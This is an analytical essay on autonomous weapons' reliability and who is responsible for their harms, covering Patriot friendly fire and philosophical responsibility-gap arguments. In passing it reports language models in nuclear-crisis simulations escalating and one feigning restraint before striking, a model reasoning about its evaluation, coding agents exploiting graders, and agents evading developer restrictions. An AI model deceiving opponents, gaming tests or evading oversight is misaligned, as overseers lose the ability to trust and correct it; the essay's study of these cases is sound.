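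Poor connections between systems can also cause errors. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably share what they detected or match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident of the same war, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Friendly fire has continued since. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes how an American warship destroyed one US Navy jet and narrowly missed another over the Red Sea in December 2024, without killing anyone.

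Opposing weapons can also interact, and each side will know little about how the other's software works. Elkus, in War on the Rocks, mentions a worry that AI agents acting for rival states could start an accidental "flash war". No such war has happened, and the closest evidence comes from simulations.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described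 in words, without numbers.

The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level:

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95 per cent of games, a figure that does not refer to the use of nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession to the other side. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

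The last column of the table counts accidental all-out wars together with deliberate ones. Payne's design included random accidents that occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the affected player was told. GPT-5.2 had the most all-out wars, but both of them came from such accidents, after it had chosen serious but less extreme actions. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate. An observer who saw only the outcomes would have misjudged which model had chosen all-out war.

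GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in every game with one. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it restrained, and its opponents made that mistake. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched large-scale nuclear strikes. The number of games is small, and Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios.

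Threats seldom led the other side to de-escalate. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent did so only 25 per cent of the time. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, while a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 went on for 40 turns. Putting the same model on both sides therefore doesn't guarantee that the two copies will understand or restrain each other.

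### How far these results apply to weapons

Payne's models wrote moves in a game, and the instructions gave one of the leaders a risk-tolerant style, so some of the aggression may come from playing the part. All three are also older models. The results are more relevant to software that advises commanders in a crisis than to a drone that recognises vehicles, and we can't infer from them how often a real system would escalate.

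METR's results come from coding tasks, in which the model could read files, run programs and sometimes find the material that would grade it. A munition in flight has no access to a scoring program, but its designers do score it during training and testing, and a learning program could exploit a weakness in a simulator then.

The mechanism in these studies also applies to weapons. Wherever people replace a purpose with something a machine can measure, a capable enough search may satisfy the measure and miss the purpose. The frequencies don't carry over, because they depend on the model, the instructions and the range of actions available. The comparison is closest for agents that plan across many steps with many tools. It is weakest for a landmine or a munition that only matches signatures, since those weapons fail more like Patriot did.

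### Reliable for whom, and where

Wood argues that we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user, because it makes little sense to call one reliable in general. Even a rifle has no single rate of jamming. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often for a trained marine who keeps the sand out than for a novice. Conditions can also change within an hour, for instance when a sandstorm begins.

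Users matter to Wood because reliability requires predictability, and some people can predict a system better than others. A dog's owner may know what it will do when a stranger would not. Similarly, an engineer may foresee weapon behaviour that surprises the soldiers using it.

Some errors are what Wood calls "predictable misbehavior". Anti-radiation missiles generally lock on to the strongest radio source in view and cannot tell civilian sources from military ones. If a commander fires one where both are present and it hits a civilian transmitter, the missile has behaved as anyone who knew how it worked would expect. Wood blames the people who used it in the wrong place.

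This is convincing when users know a weapon's limits and are free to act on them. The Patriot crews had completed their training, but it had taught them to trust the system. Hawley adds that automation tends to weaken the competence Wood's argument relies on. Operators who mostly watch a screen get out of practice and are slower to notice problems, and people are poor at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

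Wood's argument also helps explain why a tested error rate is not enough to predict errors in the field. The drone whose software mistakes a tractor for a military truck once in a thousand sightings might make those errors at random. Or it might be wrong every time about one model of tractor, which made up one in a thousand of the vehicles on the test range. In a valley where one vehicle in ten is that model, the error rate would be one in ten. Every drone with the same software would make the same mistake, so sending more of them would not average it out.

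The error rate also depends on what is counted. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Across 41,000 coalition flights, the same two losses are a rate of one in 20,500. A commander deciding whether to trust a launch warning needs something like the first figure, while a pilot judging the risk of one flight needs something like the second.

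Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. A weapon that fails on 1 per cent of flights has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 test flights without failing, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the war, in which enemies will look for whatever confuses the software and produce more of it.

Testing may itself change how some AI agents behave. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The model misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. This concern would matter for a weapon that ran on a similar model, but it doesn't apply to a munition that compares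 signals with a stored list.

### When intentions carry through

In the same war, Patriot worked as intended against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board reports that it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successful interceptions and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The designers had built the system's automatic operation for heavy missile attacks, and the same readiness to fire led to failure when many friendly aircraft were in the sky.

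A narrow task helps because it leaves fewer ways to satisfy the specification without serving the purpose, but it is not enough if the setting changes. Patriot's automatic mode came from a system built for a different kind of war, and nobody examined the difference closely enough before using the mode. People can keep the setting stable by limiting where and when a weapon operates, or retest the weapon when the setting changes.

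Designers also need to check whether anything they did not intend would satisfy the specification. They could have run Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on recorded flights of friendly aircraft, treating each aircraft as if its answering device had failed. For a planning weapon, they could ask someone outside the team to look for the most objectionable plan that still meets the written goal. For a weapon with scores, they could vary the number of targets, which would have exposed the −5 penalty for the tower. For a weapon that learned, they could separate things that always occurred together in training, such as radars and airfields.

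These checks have to come early. Hawley says the Pentagon usually fixes a weapon's requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until the design is nearly complete, when changing it is slow and expensive. He would rather let requirements and design develop together as people learn how the system behaves.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control over the system. Hawley agrees that crews need more expertise, but doubts that people can reliably supervise such a fast system. He also accepts that a mass missile attack may require a high level of automation. After 2003, the Army changed its training to include incidents like the two shootdowns and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

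## The argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, US Central Command disciplined nobody. Investigators could still identify things people might have done differently, such as narrowing the criteria for classifying a missile as hostile. Some philosophers expect that once weapons learn and choose targets for themselves, even a full investigation will sometimes find nobody to blame. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

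### How programmers lose control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people normally divide responsibility for a product. Owners who burn down their house with an ordinary candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because normal use gives owners no reason to expect an explosion. Matthias explains this difference in terms of control. When a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, the operator can predict and direct it, so control passes to the operator, and responsibility with it.

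This arrangement fails if nobody can predict the machine. Matthias imagines a robot pet that experiments with how it walks, finds that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents did not ask for it, so he asks whether anyone deserves the blame.

In his account, programmers lose control gradually as their techniques change. He does not sort the steps by the two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, but most of them weaken one more than the other:

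| Technique | What happens to the programmer's position | Condition it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Code written line by line | The programmer can inspect, explain and correct every step | Neither |
| Expert system that reasons from stored rules | The programmer may not know in what order the program uses the rules, but can still read and correct them | Control, slightly |
| Neural network | The programmer cannot read what the network has learned and has to infer it from tests | Knowledge |
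| Reinforcement learning that continues in use | Test results go out of date, and the programmer has to allow errors because the program learns from them | Both |
| Genetic programming | Simulated evolution writes the program | Both |
| Agent that acts out of sight | The programmer may discover a fault too late to step in | Control |

The programmer becomes a creator of "software organisms", whose behaviour depends increasingly on their surroundings. Matthias does not think good statistics solve the problem, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. He also thinks society can't do without such machines, so he doesn't call for a ban. He wants law and moral practice to find a way of dealing with harm that nobody could sufficiently control.

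The robot pet example also shows a weakness in the argument. Although the manufacturer could not have foreseen the gallop, it could easily have foreseen that a toy that changes its own gait might run into a child, and that is usually enough to blame the manufacturer.

For weapons, the most serious step is letting a network keep learning while in use. A network that has stopped learning is still hard to interpret, but testers can at least measure how often it errs in given conditions.

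### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the idea to war. He imagines a sophisticated AI, flying an armed aircraft, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has identified them correctly and bombs them for a reason. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it is avenging other robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when the pilot is an AI.

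His argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. They cannot justly hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. They cannot justly hold the commander responsible.
4. They cannot justly hold the machine responsible.
5. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

Premise 1 is about why responsibility matters, so it does not depend on control or knowledge. Sparrow thinks that if nobody can answer for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rules of war must also apply to someone, and courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically do so because of their nature,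 and he counts anti-personnel mines among them.

Premise 2 relies on both conditions. Sparrow argues that programmers cannot control or predict what a weapon will do once it learns from experience, just as parents do not control children who have left home. He would still blame negligent programmers. But if the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, he thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle.

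Premise 3 depends mainly on the commander's lack of control. Artillery officers do not know exactly where each shell will land, and we still hold them responsible for the people it kills, so unpredictability alone does not excuse a commander. Sparrow thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence but do not determine what it does. Premise 4 depends on his view that only something that can suffer punishment can be morally responsible.

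Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions without fully understanding the moral significance of what they do. Commanders do not fully control these children, who are not mature enough to take the blame themselves. An army could blame the commander anyway, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the commander. He also thinks it would be unfair to the victims to hold nobody responsible.

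He doubts that requiring human approval for each attack would help for long. Combat is getting faster and enemies attack radio links, so armies will want weapons that need no approval. A pilot who fires because software has labelled an aircraft hostile also relies on that label being right, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did.

Sparrow moves too quickly from an agent's autonomy to the conclusion that nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Someone who orders a murder is responsible for it even though the murderer also acts freely. A weapon's autonomy therefore excuses the people who sent it only if it also deprives them of the control or knowledge that responsibility requires. He also leaves out armies and states, which might be responsible as institutions.

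Matthias and Sparrow both hold that a responsibility gap exists, that autonomous machines make it a new problem, and that ordinary blame cannot close it. Some critics deny that there is a gap. Others accept that nobody will deserve blame for certain deaths but say this is neither new nor a reason to forbid the weapons.

### Agent or tool

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that there is a gap. He finds it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible for what it does, and premise 4 is false. It may also have rights, in which case sending it to war could wrong it. If it isn't an agent, he thinks we should treat it as we would an institution, because it consists of decision procedures that people set up, and it makes no moral difference whether software or office workers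 carry them out.

In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Robillard says that the people behind a weapon that is not an agent are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. He accepts that nobody is responsible for an accident that nobody could have foreseen, but the same is true when ordinary equipment fails unforeseeably. He also worries that talk of a responsibility gap gives designers and commanders an excuse not to examine their own decisions.

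A commenter on the post accepted that Robillard might be right in principle, but thought a practical gap could remain. Some people program the weapon to learn, and others program it to fire when a situation resembles what it has learned. Neither task alone would cause the attack, and it may be very hard to work out how much each person contributed.

Such evidence can be hard to obtain. After the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, specialists could read the drone's files only because its computer was not encrypted. Encryption would have made it harder to find out what the people behind the strike had done, but they would have been just as much to blame. Better records can reduce this problem, but they could not help if Sparrow were right that nobody is to blame.

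In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich discusses a possibility that Robillard's choice leaves out. A machine might be a minimal agent, which pursues goals using information about the world but can't respond to moral reasons. We couldn't blame such a machine, but it would be more than a tool. Animals can also act without being open to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) points out that we don't hold a dog responsible for knocking over a vase.

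Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the human example of James Bulger, a toddler murdered in England in 1993 by two ten-year-old boys. They say that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully morally responsible for Bulger's death. The murder was not an accident in Robillard's sense, so it fits none of his alternatives.

If an autonomous weapon is a minimal agent, a responsibility gap is possible, but it does not follow that commanders are blameless. Himmelreich himself rejects the argument for a gap because it assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. He thinks superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

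### Knowingly releasing something unpredictable

Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that child soldiers may not be fully responsible for the people they kill. But they think Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, is clearly responsible for the killings those children committed, and so are his adult lieutenants. They add that it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys to a car and then fail to supervise them, and no less negligent if the learner can almost drive.

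Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, applies this reasoning to weapons. The people who deploy one cannot know what it will do at a particular moment. But they know it is likely to behave in ways they have not foreseen, and they choose to impose that risk on anyone in the area. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist. The driver has no control during the seizure, but knew the risk and decided to drive.

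This is a strong reply to premise 3. Sparrow treats the weapon's independence as an excuse for the commander, but the commander knew the weapon was independent and decided whether to launch it.

The blame may still not match the harm. A pilot who deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers commits murder, but a commander who releases an autonomous aircraft that might bomb them takes an unjustified risk with other people's lives, which is closer to manslaughter. In Sparrow's example, we could blame the commander for taking the risk and the designers for any careless testing, but nobody for a deliberate massacre.

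Suppose two commanders release identical aircraft with the same carelessness, but only one aircraft encounters soldiers trying to surrender, and it massacres them. If we blame the commanders only for the risk they took, we must blame them equally, despite the different outcomes. Philosophers disagree about whether bad luck can make someone more blameworthy.

Blaming someone for recklessness also requires that they took an unreasonable risk, and Leveringhaus accepts that the risk may be reasonable. Suppose tests show that the radar-hunting munition hits a civilian object on one flight in 10,000, while shelling the same radar would do so in one attack in 1,000. A commander who has to silence the radar and chooses the munition has made the more careful choice. If it then kills a technician at a weather station, we can hardly call the commander reckless.

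*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes the stricter view that people who knowingly run a risk are responsible for it and become candidates for punishment if the harm occurs. But the example of the driver with epilepsy is convincing mainly because we assume the driver should not have been driving. If the driver had gone years without a seizure and a doctor had approved their return to driving, many people would see the crash as a misfortune. The chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences were unforeseeable. There may also be one when someone foresaw the risk and was right to take it.

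A less predictable weapon can therefore make it easier to decide who is to blame. A commander who releases a wildly unpredictable weapon among civilians is plainly reckless and is responsible for the harm. Blame is harder to assign when a weapon is reliable enough for a careful commander to use and fails anyway.

### A tolerated rate of failure

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons, but argue that this alone does not make the weapons impermissible. They start with the example of a bridge. Society decides how reliable it has to be by weighing the cost of building it against the value of having it and the harm if it fails. They call this required reliability the tolerance level. A driver who takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons is to blame if it collapses, and so is an engineer who put too much sand in the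 concrete. But nobody is to blame if a sound bridge collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, because making it strong enough to survive would have wasted resources that could do more good elsewhere.

For some products, we can learn very little from a single failure. If the standard for a malaria drug allows hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that standard.

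Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities regulate the design, engineers build to the required standard, and commanders use the weapon only within its approved limits. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. But if the standard permits, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants, and everyone has done their job, nobody is to blame for the non-combatants who die.

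The main moral question for them is therefore whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They don't think it is enough to reduce the total number of deaths, because the people at risk never agreed to it and each of them is owed a justification. To explain this, they use an example from the philosopher James Lenman and extend it. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we would expect 40 deaths. A government can choose between these policies:

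| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die to protect everyone else. Policy G is unequal too, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G. The army using them takes its own soldiers out of danger, and non-combatants on the other side face less risk than from human troops. Policy H would be fairer, but they say no equivalent is available, because the technology unavoidably removes the risk for one side's soldiers but not for the other side's civilians.

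They therefore set two conditions. The weapon must put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. They leave open how likely weapons in general are to meet the first condition, which they call a deep and difficult question.

A policy like F can go unnoticed if we look only at the average risk. Suppose human troops would expose each of 1,000 farmers to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Drones reduce this to 1 in 10,000 for 990 of them, but the drones' software mistakes one model of tractor for a military truck, and the ten farmers who own that model each face a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of deaths falls from 1 to about 0.3, since 990 × 1/10,000 + 10 × 1/50 = 0.299, but those ten farmers are 20 times as likely to die as they would be with human troops. By Simpson and Müller's own principle, the army would have to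 justify the drones to them too.

A fair distribution of risk also does not give grieving relatives the answer Sparrow thinks we owe them. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. They expect people to get used to killing by robot and stop seeing it as disrespectful, as happened with artillery. This prediction may be correct, but people can get used to practices that really are disrespectful. The people under attack also may not share the conventions of the country that built the weapon.

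### Whether a gap would matter

Premise 1 would be false if an army could permissibly kill without anyone being responsible. Leveringhaus notes that moral philosophers disagree about what makes killing in war permissible. Some think it depends on the killer's intentions, while others think it depends on the target, who may be liable to attack because they are responsible for an unjust threat. If it depends on the target, an autonomous weapon might permissibly destroy a tank whose crew was about to fire on a village, even if nobody was responsible for the attack.

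This does not cover Sparrow's soldiers, who were no longer a threat. Killing them is wrong on either approach, and someone who focuses on the target can say so without identifying who is responsible. But Sparrow also thinks there must be people for the rules of war to apply to, and this part of his argument doesn't depend on whether they were liable to attack.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks defenders of the argument to explain when responsibility gaps arise and why we should worry about them. He rejects what he considers the two main worries, that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the rules for conduct in war. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that a gap would not necessarily be a moral problem. Punishment helps to prevent further harm and affirms the victim's worth, but a programmer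 may be able to prevent further harm by correcting the software, and a funeral can also affirm the victim's worth.

However, a repair happens only if someone is willing to make it. Nobody fixed Patriot's identification system before the 2003 war, although its problems were well known. People who expect to answer for a failure have a stronger reason to act. A funeral honours the dead, but the victims' own community usually holds it, and it does not require the people who sent the weapon to acknowledge that they did anything wrong.

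John Danaher had already described another possible problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He cites evidence that people who suffer a serious wrong want to punish someone. If robots cause more of these harms and nobody deserves punishment, that desire will have no proper target. Königs could reply that wanting to punish someone does not make anyone deserve it, and he would be right. But Danaher is partly worried about how people will react, and angry people may punish whoever is easiest to reach. So a gap could do harm even if it did not make each killing impermissible.

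Premise 1 faces a further difficulty because Sparrow's word "typically" allows exceptions. Suppose a weapon destroys 1,000 military vehicles as its commander intended and then, despite everyone's care, hits one ambulance. The commander is clearly responsible for the 1,000 intended strikes. If nobody is to blame for the ambulance, that is a rare exception of the kind Sparrow's principle allows. To condemn the weapon, he would have to say that the commander is not responsible even for the intended strikes, which is hard to believe when the commander sent the weapon to make them.

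### Which weapons the argument still reaches

Sparrow did not mean his argument to apply to every weapon that runs without an operator. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The Harpy and the Phalanx are comparable too, since people can find out what triggers them and decide where to use them. People who lay landmines can't know who will step on one, but they know that someone may, and we can blame them for taking that risk.

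Location also matters. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow says that in submarine warfare and attacks on air defences, the only potential targets may be military objects. Simpson and Müller add air combat, space and nearly uninhabited land. A weapon used in these places has fewer chances to kill someone whose death nobody can answer for, though Patriot's record is a reason not to assume that every aircraft is hostile. Even a purely military target may have a crew that wants to surrender.

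The argument is slightly stronger when applied to drones that recognise targets with a network that stays fixed after training. Even so, the people who field these drones can foresee the kinds of mistakes the drones will make. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators did not need to understand the software to know that people near the petrol station might die. A gap in responsibility is more plausible if a thoroughly tested drone fails despite careful use, and it then resembles the gap that arises when a sound bridge collapses in an extraordinary flood. With all these drones, it is difficult in practice to find out who did what.

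Matthias's account best fits a weapon that keeps learning in use, because no earlier test can show everything it might later do. But a commander who knows this and still releases it among civilians is probably reckless. That is a good reason not to use such a weapon, but it isn't Sparrow's reason, because the commander can be blamed.

Sparrow's argument is most convincing for the weapon he imagined, which forms its own aims and deliberately kills surrendering soldiers. Blaming its commander for taking a risk would not be the same as blaming someone for the massacre. No public evidence shows that any weapon in service forms its own aims. The AI agents that tried to get around their developers' restrictions in 2026 show that software can choose methods nobody authorised, but not that it has chosen its own aims.

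## Whether human responsibility shrinks as the machine's independence grows

Even if people always bear some responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, they might bear less as the weapon does more by itself. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) distinguishes whether an act was right from who is responsible for it and to what degree. It treats that degree as depending on what a researcher contributed and where the harm came from. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the machine's independence also matters.

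### Proportion, constancy or a threshold

Robillard doubts that autonomous weapons are agents, but he thinks that if one turned out to be an agent, responsibility would fall on it "in direct proportion to the degree of the autonomy it possessed". By an agent he means something that can guide itself by moral reasons and by reasons for belief. Learning to recognise radars doesn't give a munition this ability, so his claim would not move any responsibility to it. He also doesn't say that the people in the chain would lose whatever responsibility the machine gained.

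Hellström makes a similar-sounding claim about people's attitudes. He expects them to become more inclined to hold a robot morally responsible as its autonomous power grows, meaning it can do more on its own. Most people would probably assign no responsibility to a cruise missile, he says, but they might feel differently if it talked to the commander in flight and suggested new target coordinates. A missile that sent the same coordinates as a line of data would be just as capable, yet people would probably be slower to blame it. Hellström warns that being inclined to blame a robot does not justify blaming it, so experiments on blame can support his thesis without showing that any robot deserves blame.

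Other writers think designers remain responsible however independent the machine becomes. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They picture the agent's program as a table that controls its behaviour, and hold the designer fully responsible if the agent can't modify the table. Even if the agent can modify the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for being a moral agent, they say the designer "retains strong moral responsibility". "Strong" may be slightly less than "full", but they clearly reject the idea that enough self-modification releases the designer from responsibility.

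On this view, people remain responsible because they decided to let the agent rewrite its table and to release it. The designers' responsibility might even grow, because a machine that changes itself takes more work to make safe. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* cites a law proposed by Murphy and Woods, under which nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Those standards are harder to meet when the robot's behavior may change over time.

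A group of computing researchers and users put a similar view into five principles, known as "The Rules". They began work in 2010, and more than 50 people from nine countries had signed by the time Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, discussed them. In short:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, together with others who do so or who knowingly use it.
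2. Involving more people does not by itself reduce anyone's responsibility. Each person answers for the effects that they could reasonably foresee.
3. People who knowingly use an artefact are responsible for that use.
4. Everyone involved must make a reasonable effort to consider the people, laws and customs around the artefact.
5. Nobody who makes, promotes or evaluates an artefact should deceive its users about it or its foreseeable effects.

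Rule 4 would cover faults like Patriot's broad criteria for hostile missiles, which took too little account of a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The Rules don't specify how precisely people must foresee an effect to be responsible for it. If designers answer only for particular strikes they could have predicted, their responsibility shrinks as weapons rely more on learning, but it hardly shrinks if they answer for the kinds of harm they could have predicted. The broader reading is more plausible, for the same reason that we can blame the maker of Matthias's robot pet when it runs into a child.

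On a threshold view, some gains in independence make no difference to responsibility. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency, and argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy. In their view, these systems stay within objectives that people programmed, cannot authentically shape how they engage with the world, and lack the self-reflection that full autonomy requires. They don't rule out that future systems could be different. Their phrase "rigid boundaries" fits a munition with a stored list of signatures better than it fits language-model agents that have found methods nobody authorised. But if they are right, a munition that learns to recognise twice as many radars still takes on no responsibility. Hellström combines a threshold with degrees. He thinks it makes no sense to speak of a robot's responsibility until it can kill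 through complex internal decisions.

People may also stop deserving blame once they lose too much control or knowledge. Nothing guarantees that a machine would become blameworthy at the same point. If people reached that point first, nobody would deserve blame until the machine did, which is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe.

### A subordinate, a child and a dog

Comparing a weapon to a subordinate seems to favour the proportional view. Hellström expects soldiers to give advanced robots orders such as "Secure that hill", which leave many decisions to whoever carries them out. A human lieutenant who receives this order and shoots prisoners on the hill deserves far more blame than a lieutenant who destroys the wrong building because the commander named it by mistake.

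But the lieutenant's greater blame does not by itself reduce the commander's. If we do excuse the commander, it is because anyone could reasonably expect a trained officer to know that shooting prisoners is a crime. The comparison with a munition fails here because a commander can't rely on it to have such knowledge. Giving it a vague order is more like giving the order to someone who has never heard of prisoners.

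A weapon that can do more alone gives its designers more responsibility, because they have more to guard against. The same is true of parents at first, who don't need a stair gate until their baby can climb. Parents' responsibility falls later, when the child understands what it is doing and can answer for it, but no weapon has reached that stage. Parents also have to let their children go eventually, because children have a right to lives of their own. Designers have no such duty to a weapon, so they can keep it in the laboratory for as long as its faults worry them.

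The comparison with a trained dog best fits the view that human responsibility stays constant as a machine becomes more independent. If a guard dog bites a postman, we blame the owner, even if the dog picked up the habit by itself. The owner of a strong, unpredictable dog must also take more care than the owner of a placid one. However, a dog has drives that no trainer gave it, whereas a munition's tendencies come from its designers' choices and from the data and settings in which people let it learn. Its designers therefore have less of an excuse than a dog trainer. The comparison is also too generous to commanders, because an owner lives with one dog and sees it change, while an army may receive a thousand munitions from strangers, all with the same fault. *Probing Networked Agency* (Balogh, 2019) challenges a comparison between dogs and robots that John Sullins made in a paper on when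 a robot is a moral agent.

In these cases, people's responsibility shrinks only because someone else has come to understand the act and can answer for it. A machine's becoming harder to predict does not by itself reduce their responsibility.

### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

One person's blame doesn't shrink because someone else is also to blame, though talk of "sharing" responsibility suggests otherwise. If two nurses have to check a drug dose independently and both sign without looking, neither can reduce her blame by pointing at the other. Hellström calls this kind of excuse diffusion of responsibility. A superior may think responsibility passed to the subordinate with the order, while the subordinate thinks it stayed with the superior.

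Even if a machine one day deserved some blame, we could not simply subtract that amount from the blame its designers deserve. The designers are less responsible if they had less control, or less chance to find out what would happen. But these are facts about the designers, and we have to establish them separately from any blame the machine deserves.

Compensation differs from blame because the victim's loss is a fixed sum. If two people break a bottle worth $100, American law may let its owner recover the whole $100 from whichever of them can pay, but not $200 in total. Someone who thinks mainly about damages may therefore think of blame as a fixed sum too.

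### How much depended on one person

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that isn't a fixed sum. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. The scores add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the landslide.

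Now suppose a munition strikes a civilian radar after the designers left a fault in its software and the commander marked the wrong area.

| What it took to cause the strike | k | Score for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors together | 0 | 1 |
| Either error alone | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either error alone, or a third error by the maintenance crew | 2 | 1/3 |

In the last row, all three errors occur and take effect together. The designers' score falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the maintenance crew was careless too, although the designers' own work was no better. That conflicts with Rule 2. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility just because another also caused the injury, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might be a better name for their measure. It is a better name, because the score measures how much the outcome depended on an act,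 not how careless the act was.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame using what the person believed before acting. For each situation the person thought possible, they multiply its probability by the degree of responsibility the act would have in it, then add up the results. In one of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the rest to have the live bullet, each has blame 1/10.

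If the designers thought there was a 5% chance that releasing the munition would lead to a wrongful strike that would not otherwise happen, their blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If they instead thought that a commander's error would also have been enough to cause the strike in half of those cases, their responsibility in that half is 1/2, and their blame falls to 0.025 × 1 + 0.025 × 1/2 = 0.0375.

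This calculation rewards ignorance if we use only what people actually believed. Designers who never asked what the munition might mistake for a military radar, and so assigned no probability to an error, would have blame 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know of the danger, his blame is 0 based on what he believed. But his blame is high based on what he should have believed, because the danger was well documented and he could have measured the patient's blood pressure.

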